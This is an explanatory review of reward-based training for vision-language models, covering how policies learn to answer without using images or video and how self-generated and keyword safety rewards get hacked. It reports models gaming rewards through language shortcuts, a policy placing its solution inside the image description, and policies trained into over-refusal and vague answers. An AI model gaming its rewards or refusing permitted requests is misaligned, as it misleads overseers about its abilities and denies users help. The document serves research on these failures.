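# Self-generated rewards and reward hacking in reinforcement learning for multimodal models

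## How vision-language models are trained by reward, and why they can succeed without looking

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and produces text. People use VLMs to read charts, answer questions about photographs, solve geometry problems and interpret medical scans. Since early 2025, many research groups have tried to improve them with reinforcement learning. The model produces several outputs for a question, a scoring rule gives each output a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more probable. In the most common version, the reward depends only on whether the final answer is right. A model can often answer a question about an image correctly without using the image, and it then receives the same reward as if it had used it.

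Developers have therefore added rewards for perception. Some come from human labels or from a second model that acts as a judge. Others come from the trained model's own outputs, probabilities or judgements. All of them can fail through reward hacking, in which training raises the measured reward without improving what the designers wanted it to measure. Most of the evidence comes from 2025 and 2026 preprints on models with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

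### The parts of the model and the training loop

A VLM usually has three parts. The vision encoder is a neural network that divides the image into small patches and turns each patch into a vector, a list of numbers. A connector, often a small network, converts those vectors into image tokens, which have the same form as the language model's internal representation of words. The language model receives the image tokens and the question as one sequence and writes its output one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At every step, its attention mechanism assigns weights to the tokens from the image, the question and the output so far. This design does not guarantee that the image tokens get much weight.

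Reinforcement learning with an answer key needs images, questions and correct answers. The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to outputs, and one complete output sampled from it is called a rollout. A rollout normally consists of written reasoning followed by a final answer in a fixed format, so that a short program can extract the answer and compare it with the key.

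The standard algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for text-only mathematics and later used for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO scores several rollouts of one question against each other. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking with Deltas*, write the advantage of rollout i, whose reward is R_i, as

A_i = (R_i − mean(R)) / std(R)

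where the mean and the standard deviation run over the whole group. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) If the advantage is positive, the algorithm raises the probability of every token in that rollout; if it is negative, the algorithm lowers them. A clipping rule limits each update: once the probability of an output has moved by more than a set proportion from its old value, moving it further earns nothing.

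Suppose the question is how many bars in a chart exceed 50, and the answer key has 4. One rollout checks each bar and answers 4. Another mentions no bars and answers 4 because small whole numbers are common answers to such questions. Two more rollouts answer 3 and 5. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The update therefore reinforces the lucky guess as much as the correct reading. If the rollout that answered 3 had checked each bar but made a mistake on the last one, the update would also make that careful procedure less likely.

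Over thousands of questions, training favours reading the image over guessing, provided that reading succeeds more often. The smaller the margin, the weaker this pressure. If guessing from the text is right 80 per cent of the time and reading the image is right 85 per cent of the time, reading earns only 0.05 more reward on average. When all the rollouts in a group guess correctly, every advantage is zero, so the policy learns nothing from the question and the guessing continues.

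### Hallucinations and shortcuts

A visual hallucination is a statement about the image that the image does not support. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows a model that counts three people in a picture of four. A language shortcut is an answer drawn from the question's wording or from general knowledge instead of the image. *HallusionBench* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2023) includes the question of whether New Mexico is larger than Texas, which a model can answer "no" from memory, with or without a map.

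On an ordinary map, the shortcut gives the right answer and earns the full reward. It causes an error only if someone redraws the map. Similarly, miscounting the four people doesn't affect the answer if the question is about the colour of the wall behind them. GRPO will then reinforce the false count along with the rest of the rollout, because every token shares the rollout's advantage. An answer checker therefore misses both the shortcut and the hallucinated count when the final answer is correct.

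The two can also occur together. When Gao and colleagues removed the images from mathematics questions, a trained policy frequently invented the measurements it needed and still reached the correct answer. One question in their appendix states that two lines are parallel, gives two angles of 35° and 40°, and asks for a third. The answer is 105°, which is 180° minus the two given angles. Only the figure shows where the angles are, but anyone who has done enough such exercises might well try that subtraction without seeing it.

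Terminology varies. Guan and colleagues use "language hallucination" for a conclusion drawn without visual input, which is close to a language shortcut. They use "visual illusion" for a misreading of the image.

### Tests that separate seeing from guessing

Ordinary accuracy doesn't show whether a model reads the image or guesses well, so test designers change the image and keep the question the same. Guan and colleagues built HallusionBench from 346 images, 181 of them altered by hand, and 1,129 yes-or-no questions. Some questions can't be answered without a picture, such as whether two orange circles are the same size. Others, like the one about Texas, have answers a model may have memorized. Guan and colleagues ask this second kind with no image, with the original chart or map, and with an altered version that can reverse the right answer.

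The benchmark's question-pair accuracy credits a question only if the model answers it correctly for every version of the image. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer each time, so it fails when the right answer changes. Guessing by coin flip would succeed on a quarter of the questions with two versions and an eighth of those with three. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4V scored 31.42 per cent, while every other model in the comparison scored below 16 per cent, which is roughly chance. Those scores are now only of historical interest, but the design also helps diagnose errors. If a model gives the same answer for the altered map as it does with no map, it has probably relied on memory instead of the image. If it fails on the orange circles, it has more likely misread the image.

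ViLP, the benchmark from *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025), works on a similar principle. It has 300 questions and 900 items. In 300 items the image shows what people would expect, and in the other 600 it defies expectation, as a picture of a blue banana would. A model that received no images still got 92.33 per cent of the expected items right, so high accuracy on those items isn't evidence that a model used the images. On the unexpected items, humans scored 98.33 per cent and the best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 70 per cent.

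A model can score poorly on counterfactual images without taking a shortcut. It may misperceive the image, lack the common knowledge that the question requires, or avoid answers that contradict fact. *VLind-Bench* (2024) raises this objection to earlier tests that used such images, and it uses four types of question to tell these causes apart.

### Taking the image away from a trained model

A blunter test removes the image altogether. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open VLM from Alibaba with about 7 billion parameters, on some 39,000 visual reasoning questions, once with GRPO and once with its variant DAPO. Training included the images. They then evaluated the models on six benchmarks of mainly mathematical questions, with the original image, with a plain black or white image in its place, or with the image tokens dropped and only the text supplied. Average accuracy, in per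 cent, was as follows.

| Training | Original image | Black or white image | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 62.0 | 59.8 | 58.3 |
| DAPO | 55.8 | 55.4 | 56.3 |

The GRPO policy kept 94 per cent of its score without images. Its largest losses were about six points, on the geometry benchmark Geo3k and the school mathematics set MMK12. (The paper gives a text-only score of 34.1 on the benchmark MathVista, but this looks like a misprint, because the stated drop of 3.5 points and the stated average both imply 62.0.) The DAPO policy averaged half a point higher without images than with them. That gap has no error estimate, so it is safer to conclude only that images made no measurable difference to the policy's average. Gao and colleagues go further and conclude that the policy treats images as noise, but its MMK12 score rose 1.4 points with text only and fell 3.7 points with a blank image.

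It is less clear how much of this blindness the training caused, because Gao and colleagues did not test the original model without images. With images, that model averaged 43.0, 15 points below what the GRPO policy later scored without them, but this starting score may understate its ability. Gao and colleagues report 40.6 on MathVista for the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B, whereas *Visionary-R1* (Xia, Zang and colleagues, 2025) reports 61.5 for the same model on a benchmark of the same name. Differences in prompting, sampling or answer extraction could explain the gap. If they do, part of the apparent gain from training comes from learning to answer in the expected format. Testing without images also cannot show whether a model guessed from the wording or recalled a test question from earlier training. The ablation does show that high scores on these six benchmarks are poor evidence that these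 policies use the images.

### Proposed causes

The oldest explanation is that the language model is stronger than the vision encoder. Guan and colleagues attribute failures on HallusionBench to a language bias that overshadows the image and to the limited ability of the vision components. This is plausible because the language model usually has most of the parameters and has been trained extensively on text alone. But their experiment compares finished models and never varies the strength of one part while holding the other fixed, so it documents the bias without showing what causes it.

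One result from Gao and colleagues is some evidence against this explanation. When they hid random patches of the test images from Qwen2.5-VL-7B before any reinforcement learning, its average score fell from 42.9 to 27.5. The model therefore depended heavily on the picture, even though it had the same language component and encoder as the later policies. After GRPO, a blank picture lowered the score by 2.2 points. I would not rely on the comparison, because the manipulations differ, and a partly hidden diagram may mislead a model where a blank one only leaves it to guess.

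 It does, however, direct some suspicion at the training as well as at the architecture.

Regularities in the text of the data are easier to demonstrate. A model without images scored 92.33 per cent on ViLP's expected items, which shows how much a question's wording can give away, and the text of the parallel-lines exercise contains nearly all of its numbers. Answer formats can also help a model succeed without looking. About 42 per cent of the 272,600 question-answer pairs on which Xia and colleagues trained were multiple choice, where even a random pick is sometimes right. None of this is unique to reinforcement learning, but rewarding correct answers can train the policy to exploit whatever regularities the data contain.

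Xia and colleagues blame easy training questions. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with GRPO on 11 public datasets, combined without filtering, and found that the policy learned to write short, uninformative reasoning. This was enough for the easy training questions but failed on harder ones. When asked how many shipments in a stem-and-leaf plot had exactly 56 boxes, the trained policy wrote that it needed to look for 56 in the plot and answered 1. The plot has 50, 53 and 59, so the correct answer is 0. Training barely changed the MathVista score, which went from 61.5 to 61.8, and lowered the score on the general benchmark MMBench from 82.1 to 78.6. (Their text gives that drop as 1.5 points, but their table shows 3.5.) The sample outputs and benchmark scores are consistent with this explanation but don't rule out others, because Xia and colleagues ran no blank-image test and did not compare training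 on easy questions with training on hard ones.

Another cause is the reward itself. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a scoring rule as a form of compression that assigns the same score to many different behaviours. If only the final answer counts, a valid derivation and a guess with an invented justification can score the same, so training does not favour the derivation. Gao and colleagues changed the training objective by adding a term that favours outputs which change when parts of the image disappear, and average accuracy on the six benchmarks rose from 62.0 to 64.0. Better accuracy is only indirect evidence of better looking, though, and their blind test covers only the policies trained without the new term. *When Does a Video-Language Model Stop Watching?* (Xu, 2026) reports a shortcut that grew during training under a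 reward for correct answers, which also suggests that the reward contributes to the problem.

The remaining explanation is that the image may lose influence during long outputs, as the model's own text makes up more and more of the sequence it attends to. Liu and colleagues tested eight reasoning models on five perception benchmarks, and all eight hallucinated more than the Qwen2.5-VL models they were derived from. Models trained only with reinforcement learning declined less than models that had first learned to imitate written reasoning. The reasoning models also gave less attention to image tokens and more to the instructions, and this imbalance grew when the researchers steered a model towards longer reasoning.

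To find the point at which further reasoning stops helping, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, interrupted three reasoning VLMs at commas, full stops and line breaks and demanded an immediate answer. Accuracy rose at first and then levelled off, and on two benchmarks that depend heavily on vision it ended more than 2 points below its peak. They then had GPT-5 classify the errors of one of the models, Vision-R1. Perception errors made up 55.23 per cent and logic errors 33.05 per cent, and the rest came from missing knowledge. They also report a figure of 32.35 per cent for perception errors that an earlier answer would have avoided, but it is unclear whether this is a share of all errors or of perception errors alone. They write that most perception errors were recoverable, which fits the first reading, since about 59 per cent of perception errors would then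 be recoverable. The measure is generous, as Tian and colleagues acknowledge, because an error counts as recoverable if the model gives the right answer at any one of many interruptions, and some of those answers will be luck.

Attention weights are only a proxy for how much a model uses the image, and the decline that Tian and colleagues plot comes from a single randomly chosen problem. Their intervention is better evidence. When they reinserted the image at four points in the reasoning, attention to it jumped and average accuracy was about 1.5 points higher than with ordinary reasoning. Fading attention therefore seems to be real and to lower accuracy, but the effect is small compared with the failure to use the image in Gao and colleagues' ablation. It also explains hallucination more naturally than shortcuts, since a model that makes errors about a chart because its attention faded has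 still processed the chart at least once.

This work appears to conflict with that of Xia and colleagues, who associate short reasoning with shortcuts and longer reasoning with better accuracy. Liu and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the two. They find that performance tends to rise with reasoning length and then fall, that the best length differs between tasks, and that forcing a reasoning model to leave its reasoning empty also hurts perception. The content of the extra text probably matters as well, since Xia and colleagues obtained their longer outputs by making the policy describe the image before it reasoned.

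### Reward hacking and the sources of reward

Wang and colleagues define reward hacking using two functions: r*(x, y), the true value of output y for input x, which nobody can measure directly, and r̃(x, y), the reward that training uses in its place. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts probability towards outputs with high r̃ and lower r*. The GRPO policy in the blank-image test may not have been reward hacking under this strict definition, because its accuracy with images was also well above that of the original model. Training served the aim if the aim was correct answers, but if it was answers based on the image, much of the reward went to something else. The looser definition, in which measured reward rises without the intended achievement, fits the case better, but applying it also requires specifying what was intended.

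The reward can come from an answer key, from people, from an outside judge or from the policy itself. An answer key is easy to apply and hard to dispute, but it covers only the final answer. Human labels can also cover the description of the image, but they are expensive. In the usual method, a reward model learns to predict human preferences as a single score, so a response may score well for its authoritative tone or tidy formatting rather than its accuracy. An outside judge, typically another AI model, costs less than human annotators, but its errors carry over into the reward.

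Rewards from the policy itself need no perception labels and no second model. Xia and colleagues used one to counter shortcuts. The policy describes the image, and its own language model then answers the question from the description, without the image. The description earns a reward if that answer matches the key. In a smaller experiment that trained only on chart questions, plain GRPO scored 59.0 on MathVista, below the original model's 61.5. Requiring a description raised the score to 62.6, and rewarding the description raised it to 64.6. Vision-SR1, discussed later, also has a model test its own description this way.

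This reward could also be hacked. A policy can pass the test by writing the solution where the description belongs, so Xia and colleagues instructed the language model to return "Hacking Sample" whenever a description contained reasoning or answers. They also report that in one run, with only a weak penalty for drifting from the original model, the policy replaced the description with a short chain of reasoning and left the reasoning section empty. That run scored 60.7 on MathVista. A penalty that started strong and gradually relaxed largely solved the problem.

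## A video model that learned to answer without the video

Gao and colleagues tested finished policies without images, which showed how much the policies relied on images but not when that reliance changed. In June 2026, Xu looked for the timing by following a single model through training, using videos instead of still images. Xu trained Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B, which receives a video as a series of frames, with GRPO on questions about videos and tested saved copies of the policy along the way.

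### The shuffle test and the sudden rise

The test uses 640 questions about real web videos from the NExT-QA dataset. Each question has five options and asks about the order or progress of events, such as what a child does after falling over. The policy answers each question twice, once with the frames in order and once with them shuffled. Xu measures the share of answers that stay the same, whether or not they are right. A policy that never used the video would score 1, and one that guessed at random on the shuffled version would score about 0.2. Xu treats a high score as evidence of a shortcut, because shuffling destroys the order that the questions ask about.

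When the reward depended only on correct answers, the score rose from about 0.75–0.78 to 0.91 between steps 16 and 24, then levelled off. A second run with another random seed showed the same rise. Sampling error on 640 questions is 2 to 3 percentage points either way, so the choice of test questions doesn't explain the jump.

A less alarming possibility is that some of the rise reflects steadier answers, with no change in how much the policy uses the video. A model that gives two options similar probabilities may switch between them for trivial reasons, and reinforcement learning tends to make it favor one more strongly. Testing the same checkpoints on slightly darker frames, which should not change any answer, would show how much of the rise comes from this effect.

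### How many questions need the frames in order

The score is also hard to read without knowing how often shuffling removes the answer. Imagine a perfect viewer taking the test. It gives the same answer whenever the shuffled frames still settle the question. When they don't, it has to guess, and it matches its original answer one time in five. If a share n of the questions needs the order, its score is

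(1 − n) + 0.2n = 1 − 0.8n

A perfect viewer would score 0.91, the trained policy's value, if 11 per cent of the questions needed the order. It would score 0.75, the value from before the rise, if 31 per cent did.

Published tests suggest that n is small for NExT-QA. According to *Lost in Time* (2024), the video model Tarsier-34B scored 79.0 per cent on the dataset, and lost 0.5 points when the frames were shuffled and 1.4 points when the videos were played backwards. It scored 71.3 per cent with one random frame and 47.6 per cent with the text alone. Guessing would give 20 per cent.

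NExT-QA also contains questions about causes, so the temporal questions that Xu selected might depend more on frame order. In *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?*, Sadhu and Cooper (2026) gave 300 of NExT-QA's temporal questions to several models, including Qwen3-VL-8B before and after GRPO, and found no clear advantage for ordered frames in any of the 11 evaluations. Across all three of their test sets, 38 of 41 confidence intervals for that advantage included zero. The intervals were typically about 10 points wide, so the tests could have missed a modest advantage, and gains on some questions may have cancelled losses on others. But Sadhu and Cooper also give a reason to expect little effect from shuffling. Shuffled frames still show objects, their states and other physical clues, so a viewer who sees a whole egg in one frame and a fried egg in another can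 tell which came first.

Other benchmarks do depend on frame order. In *RTime-QA* (2025), a model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both versions of an event. Shuffling the frames cut open models' accuracy from 34.1–66.8 per cent to 3.4–7.4 per cent. GPT-5 solved 3.0 per cent of the items in *TimeBlind* (2026) with shuffled frames and 1.5 per cent with no video. The effect is smaller in *Moment-Video* (2026), a benchmark of brief events, where shuffling lowered three models' scores by 2.4 to 7.9 points.

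*Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (2025) offers a way to select suitable questions. It first sets aside questions that can be answered without the video or with the frames in any order, then classes a question as temporal only if a strong model answers it correctly with ordered frames and wrongly with shuffled ones. Some unsuitable questions will still pass because the model's guesses vary. Even so, such a filter would make Xu's score much easier to interpret, because an unchanged answer would more often be a bad sign.

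### What the penalty pays for

Xu tried to suppress the shortcut by taking reward away from correct answers that survive shuffling. For an output in the required format, the reward is

R = 0.1 + 0.9c − λcs

where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, s is 1 if the answer stays the same after shuffling and 0 if it changes, and λ is the strength of the penalty. The possible rewards are:

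| Formatted answer | No penalty | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, changes after shuffling | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Correct, survives shuffling | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Wrong | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The penalty lowered the score, which settled at 0.91 without it, 0.67 at strength 1 and 0.48 at strength 2. Accuracy on intact videos also fell, from 0.82 without the penalty to 0.61 and 0.55 respectively. Xu thinks that shortcuts had inflated the original accuracy and that the penalty removed the inflated part.

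The reward table suggests another reading. Suppose a question asks what a man picks up, and several frames show a cup. A policy that identifies objects correctly will answer "cup" whether or not the frames are in order. At penalty strength 1, answering correctly in both cases earns 0, while any wrong answer earns 0.1. The penalty therefore gives a higher reward for wrong answers than for correct ones on every question that can still be answered from the shuffled frames.

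GRPO can turn a reward difference of 0.1 into a large difference in advantage because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards within each group. If three of four rollouts correctly answer "cup" and one wrongly answers "plate", the rewards at strength 1 are 0, 0, 0 and 0.1, with a mean of 0.025 and a standard deviation of about 0.043. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of −0.58 and the wrong one gets +1.73. At strength 2, the rewards are −1, −1, −1 and 0.1, but the advantages are the same.

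A stronger penalty makes a difference in more varied groups. If each rollout has its own shuffled counterpart, a group might contain one correct answer that changes under shuffling, one correct answer that stays the same, and two wrong answers. The wrong answers have an advantage of −0.49 at penalty strength 1 and +0.07 at strength 2, so the stronger penalty mildly encourages errors even when the group contains a rollout with full reward.

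Tarsier-34B did so well on NExT-QA from text alone that some of the original accuracy was probably inflated. But the fall in accuracy is not evidence of this, since these incentives would also lower the accuracy of a policy that used every frame. Without a penalty, at most 9 per cent of answers were both correct and sensitive to shuffling, because only 9 per cent changed. At strength 2, the share was between 7 and 52 per cent, because 55 per cent of answers were correct and 48 per cent did not change. The penalty may therefore have taught the policy to use frame order on many more questions, or on no more than before.

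The lower score is weak evidence for a different reason. Xu used shuffling in both the penalty and the test, so a policy could learn to notice jumbled motion and switch to another option. It would earn full reward for saying "cup" on the intact video and "plate" on the shuffled one, and it would pass the test without tracking events any better. Random answers also produce a low score. Pairs of intact videos that show the same scene with different events would be a better test, because a policy has to get both right.

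### Starting the penalty early or late

To test whether timing matters, Xu took checkpoints of the unpenalised run from before, during and after the rise and trained each for 50 more steps with the penalty at strength 1. Adding the penalty before the rise prevented the shortcut from forming, but adding it after the policy had settled was much less effective. Xu concludes that there is a critical window for intervention.

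The late start had a harder task in the same 50 steps, since its score began at 0.91. GRPO could also produce this result without anything special about shortcuts. Once a policy is very sure of its answers, all the rollouts for a question tend to agree. If those answers also all stay the same after shuffling, the rollouts earn equal rewards and the penalty provides no training signal. While the answers still vary, the penalty can affect some rollouts more than others, and GRPO can learn from the difference. The advice to start early would still hold under this explanation, but it would apply to almost any change of reward.

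In another of Xu's runs, which had a penalty of strength 1 from the first step, the policy developed the shortcut and later lost much of it. It is also unclear why this penalty allowed the shortcut to form when one added shortly before the rise prevented it. Variation between runs may explain the difference. *SimHack* (2026), which tries to predict when reward hacking will begin, treats the starting time as a probability distribution because hacking can begin at different times in repeated runs of the same training recipe.

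Xu's evidence consists of seven runs by one author, on one model, with one kind of penalty. Each penalty strength and starting time was tried only once. Only the unpenalised recipe was run with a second seed, for 80 steps compared with 500 in the main run. The jump in the score is the best supported finding, and the evidence for the critical window is much weaker.

### Whether other experiments find the same onset

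Liang, Ou and colleagues (2026) ran the closest comparison in *Uncovering Shortcut Amplification in Video RLVR*. They also trained Qwen3-VL-8B with GRPO and tested checkpoints during training, but they replaced the key segments of each video with related but irrelevant clips from a video generator instead of shuffling. They kept the question and options and added "None of the above" as the new correct answer. During training, the rate at which the policy chose the original answer on altered videos drew closer to its accuracy on intact ones. This supports Xu's claim that shortcuts grow under a reward for correct answers, although a policy that had merely learned to avoid "None of the above" would produce a similar pattern.

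Liang and colleagues, however, describe a gradual change. They trained on 20,000 questions in batches of 128, or about 156 steps. Xu's jump came after roughly 8,000 to 12,000 examples, in batches of 512. If both batch sizes count questions, a similar jump should have appeared around the middle of Liang and colleagues' run.

They also measured entropy, the policy's uncertainty about the next token, with and without the video, feeding it the same reference answers both times. The difference is how much the video reduces uncertainty. During training, uncertainty with the video fell and the difference shrank, so the video contributed less to the policy's confidence even as that confidence grew. But the average covers every token, including stock phrases that become predictable with or without a video, and these may account for part of the decline.

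For still images, the change is slower and depends on the model. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on geometry problems in two 400-step runs. They tested it on pairs of coordinate plots that differ in one point, and counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right. Accuracy on the pairs rose slightly at first, but stayed below its starting value of 0.455 from step 200 onward and ended at 0.407 and 0.413. Meanwhile, accuracy on the geometry benchmark rose from 0.175 to 0.436 and 0.453. In a separate comparison with a 7-billion-parameter model, training on real images improved accuracy on the pairs by 3.5 points.

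*Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports evidence to the contrary for Xu's own model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The paper's benchmark, DyBench, has 1,507 pairs of videos in which the same scene unfolds differently, such as a door opening in one and closing in the other. Ordinary GRPO raised the share of pairs that the model got entirely right from 50.4 to 52.4 per cent. The gain is small, and comparing only the start and end of training could miss a temporary decline. But the share should have fallen if training had largely stopped the model from using the video. The training data mixed text, images and video, which may have affected the result.

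None of these experiments varies when a penalty begins, so Xu's timing result has no independent support from work on images or video. *Countdown-Code* (2026) offers a loose parallel from text tasks. Removing examples of cheating from the data before reinforcement learning kept cheating near zero throughout. But a penalty during reinforcement learning also reduced the cheating rate to below 20 per cent in a model that had already learned to cheat, without hurting legitimate performance. That penalty applied when the training system detected cheating, whereas Xu's also applies to answers that are correct for good reasons.

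### Penalties that spare correct answers

Several groups have used altered images or videos in training without rewarding a correct answer less than a wrong one. The simplest way is to add a bonus. *Video-R1* (2025) gives correct answers extra reward when the policy does better with ordered frames than with shuffled ones. Du and colleagues point out that GRPO can cancel such a bonus. If two of four rollouts are correct and each gets an extra 0.3, the rewards are 1.3, 1.3, 0 and 0, but the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, the same as without the bonus. In their comparison, the Video-R1 method still scored 54.5 per cent on the DyBench pairs against 52.4 for GRPO, so either the cancellation is incomplete or the runs differ by chance.

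Liang and colleagues change the size of each update instead. They multiply each token's advantage by a weight between 0.8 and 1.2, which depends partly on how much the token's probabilities shift when some frames are shuffled. Because the weight is always positive, a token from a correct answer can get less credit, but training never pushes its probability down. On the benchmark Video-MME, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 68.2 per cent with this method, 65.9 without the shuffling component and 65.4 with plain GRPO. The trained policy also chose fewer shortcut answers on the videos with replaced segments. That result is better evidence than Xu's lower score, because training used shuffled frames and the test did not.

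For still images, *ProSR* (2026) compares reasoning about the original image with reasoning about a blank one. It applies a limited penalty only when both lead to the same answer and the policy's uncertainty changes in a very similar way during each. Other methods act on the policy's probabilities. The training objective in *CFPO* (2026) penalises predictions that stay the same when visual cues are suppressed, and *CPPO* (2026) applies similar pressure only to tokens that depend on perception. Gao and colleagues balance their term for missing parts of the image with one that keeps outputs stable under harmless disturbances, which discourages the policy from reacting to every change.

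Du and colleagues address the cup problem most directly. Before training, they have a text-only model read each question and its answer and predict whether flipping the video or playing it backwards would change the answer. The policy then earns reward on the altered video for giving a different answer if the model predicted a change, and for keeping the same answer, such as "cup", if it did not. With training on both the original and altered videos, the policy's share of correct DyBench pairs rose to 58.1 per cent. Many of those pairs use the same flips and reversals as training, but the gains extended to pairs with reordered segments, which training never used. The method depends on the text-only model's predictions, and when an answer should change, it rewards any different answer, including a wrong one.

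Another approach is to keep the reward unchanged and choose questions that require looking at the image. Ye and colleagues asked for the coordinates of points described only by their position, such as the lowest point in a plot, and made pairs of plots with that point in different places. With an ordinary reward for correctness and format, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 42.5 to 87.5 per cent on plots more crowded than any in its training. At step 30, the model trained on real images had reached 74 per cent, while a version trained on grey canvases had barely improved.

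## What happens when cheap automated rewards are optimised

Testing whether an answer depends on the image takes extra computation, because the policy has to process an altered version of each image or video. Scoring the text of an output with fixed rules takes much less computation. Such rules can check whether the text contains certain words, follows a format or refuses a dangerous request. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined what policies learn from these rules. They trained Qwen3-VL models with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, mostly on requests that the model should either answer or refuse.

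### Three rewards for safety questions

Each safety question combines an image with a request. Yao and colleagues took the questions from existing safety benchmarks and had a larger model, Qwen3.5-397B, label each one's risk and write reference responses. These answer benign requests, refuse risky ones, and answer ambiguous ones with a short safety note. Yao and colleagues first trained every policy to imitate such responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and then trained it using GRPO with one of three rewards. The main experiments left out the ambiguous questions and used 649 questions for training and 320 for testing.

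The outcome-only reward depends on the risk label and on whether the output contains a refusal phrase such as "I cannot":

| Request | Output refuses | Output does not refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| Benign | −1.5 | +1.5 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 |

All three rewards also subtract 0.01 for every word, add 0.1 if the output has more than five words, and penalise heavy repetition.

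Yao and colleagues designed the outcome-only reward to encourage over-refusal, meaning refusing requests the model should answer. It clearly does so for ambiguous requests, where refusing earns 1.5 points more than answering. On a benign request, refusing earns 3 points less than answering, so it makes sense only if the policy can't distinguish benign requests from risky ones. On a risky request, refusing earns 6 points more. Refusing therefore has the higher expected reward whenever the policy puts the probability that a request is risky above one third.

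About 36 per cent of the training questions in the main experiments are risky. A policy that ignored both the image and the request would therefore earn about 0.12 per question by always refusing and −0.12 by always answering, before the terms for length and repetition. A policy that sorted every question correctly would earn about 2.04. Telling the requests apart therefore earns the most, but a policy that can't do so would earn more by refusing than by answering.

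The outcome-only reward also does not measure the content of answers to benign requests. "There are several things in this picture" receives the full 1.5 points, and the per-word penalty means it scores higher overall than a careful 100-word reply. Training can therefore raise the reward by making answers short and vague, which is a different failure from refusing.

The answer-aware reward keeps a weaker version of the refusal scores, no longer favours refusing ambiguous requests, and adds a term for sharing words with the reference response:

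k = 3 × √(share of the reference's words that appear in the output)

This reward measures how closely an output resembles the right answer, so a wrong output can still score highly. If the reference were "The sign shows a speed limit of 40", for example, an output that gave the limit as 60 would match seven of the eight words and earn 2.81 of the 3 points.

The evidence-aware reward also checks the output against a list of things visible in the image. Qwen3.5-397B compiled these lists before training, and they have 19 entries on average. An output gains up to 0.75 for mentioning listed items and loses up to 1.6 for content words that appear in neither the list nor the reference. The check compares only words, so it can't distinguish a knife to the left of a cup from a knife to the right of it, and "there is no knife" earns credit for "knife". It can also penalise a correct description for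 saying "automobile" where the list has "car".

### Counting the failures

Yao and colleagues evaluated the trained policies with another model, Qwen3-VL-235B, which received the image, the request, the risk label, a reference response and the policy's output. It classed outputs as hacking if they were generic or irrelevant, refused unnecessarily, fell back on a stock refusal, were too cautious to be helpful, or were aimed at looking safe instead of doing the task.

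The Reward Hacking Rate (RHR) is the share of a policy's outputs that the evaluator classifies as hacking. The Newly Rewarded Failure Rate (NRFR) is the same share, counting only outputs that earn a higher training reward than the SFT model's output for the same question. The eight questions below are invented, and the rewards follow the outcome-only rules.

| Request | Output after SFT | Reward | Output after RL | Reward | Hacking? |
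|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Benign | Detailed, 100 words | 0.6 | Vague, 10 words | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2. Benign | Vague, 100 words | 0.6 | Vague, 10 words | 1.5 | Yes |
| 3. Benign | Correct, 60 words | 1.0 | Correct, 20 words | 1.4 | No |
| 4. Risky | Complies, 50 words | −3.4 | Refuses, 10 words | 3.0 | No |
| 5. Benign | Correct, 20 words | 1.4 | Refuses, 10 words | −1.5 | Yes |
| 6. Benign | Correct, 20 words | 1.4 | Correct, 20 words | 1.4 | No |
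| 7. Risky | Refuses, 10 words | 3.0 | Refuses, 10 words | 3.0 | No |
| 8. Benign | Correct, 20 words | 1.4 | Correct, 30 words | 1.3 | No |

Three of the eight outputs after reinforcement learning (RL) are reward hacks, so the RHR is 37.5 per cent. The reward rose on questions 1 to 4, and two of the four outputs for those questions are reward hacks, so the NRFR is 50 per cent.

Yao and colleagues interpret an NRFR above the RHR as a sign that reinforcement learning creates failures. Question 2 is a counterexample, because the answer was already vague after SFT and only became shorter, yet it counts towards the NRFR. The comparison does show that hacking outputs gained reward more often than outputs in general. That is a useful warning about the reward, but it doesn't show how many of the failures are new.

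The other two measures compare the evaluator's scores, from 0 to 10, for the SFT output and the output after reinforcement learning. The Reward-Oracle Gap (ROG) is the average change in score, where "oracle" means the evaluator, which can be wrong. The Worse Rate (WR) is the share of questions on which the score fell. Changes of +2, +2, −1, −1 and −1 would give an ROG of +0.2 and a WR of 60 per cent, so a policy can improve on average while most of its outputs get worse.

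### Hacking rates by model size

The RHR on benign and risky questions, in per cent, was as follows.

| Reward | 2B | 4B | 8B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | 42.6 | 33.2 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Answer-aware | 25.5 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 11.9 |
| Evidence-aware, checked by keywords | 27.7 | 20.0 | 17.2 | 14.1 |

Under the outcome-only reward, quality fell by an average of 0.98 points at 2B and 0.64 at 32B, which is better evidence of harm than the NRFR. The RHR can also understate the harm. At 32B, the evaluator classed 18.3 per cent of the outputs as hacking but scored 54.9 per cent of the outputs below the SFT model's. The per-word penalty may explain the gap, since a shorter answer can lose useful detail without becoming generic. Repeating the run without that penalty would test this.

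The answer-aware reward produced a positive ROG at every model size (+0.21, +0.48, +0.01 and +0.22, from smallest to largest), but the WR was still 40.0, 35.3, 41.7 and 26.4 per cent. At 8B, gains on some questions almost exactly offset losses on others.

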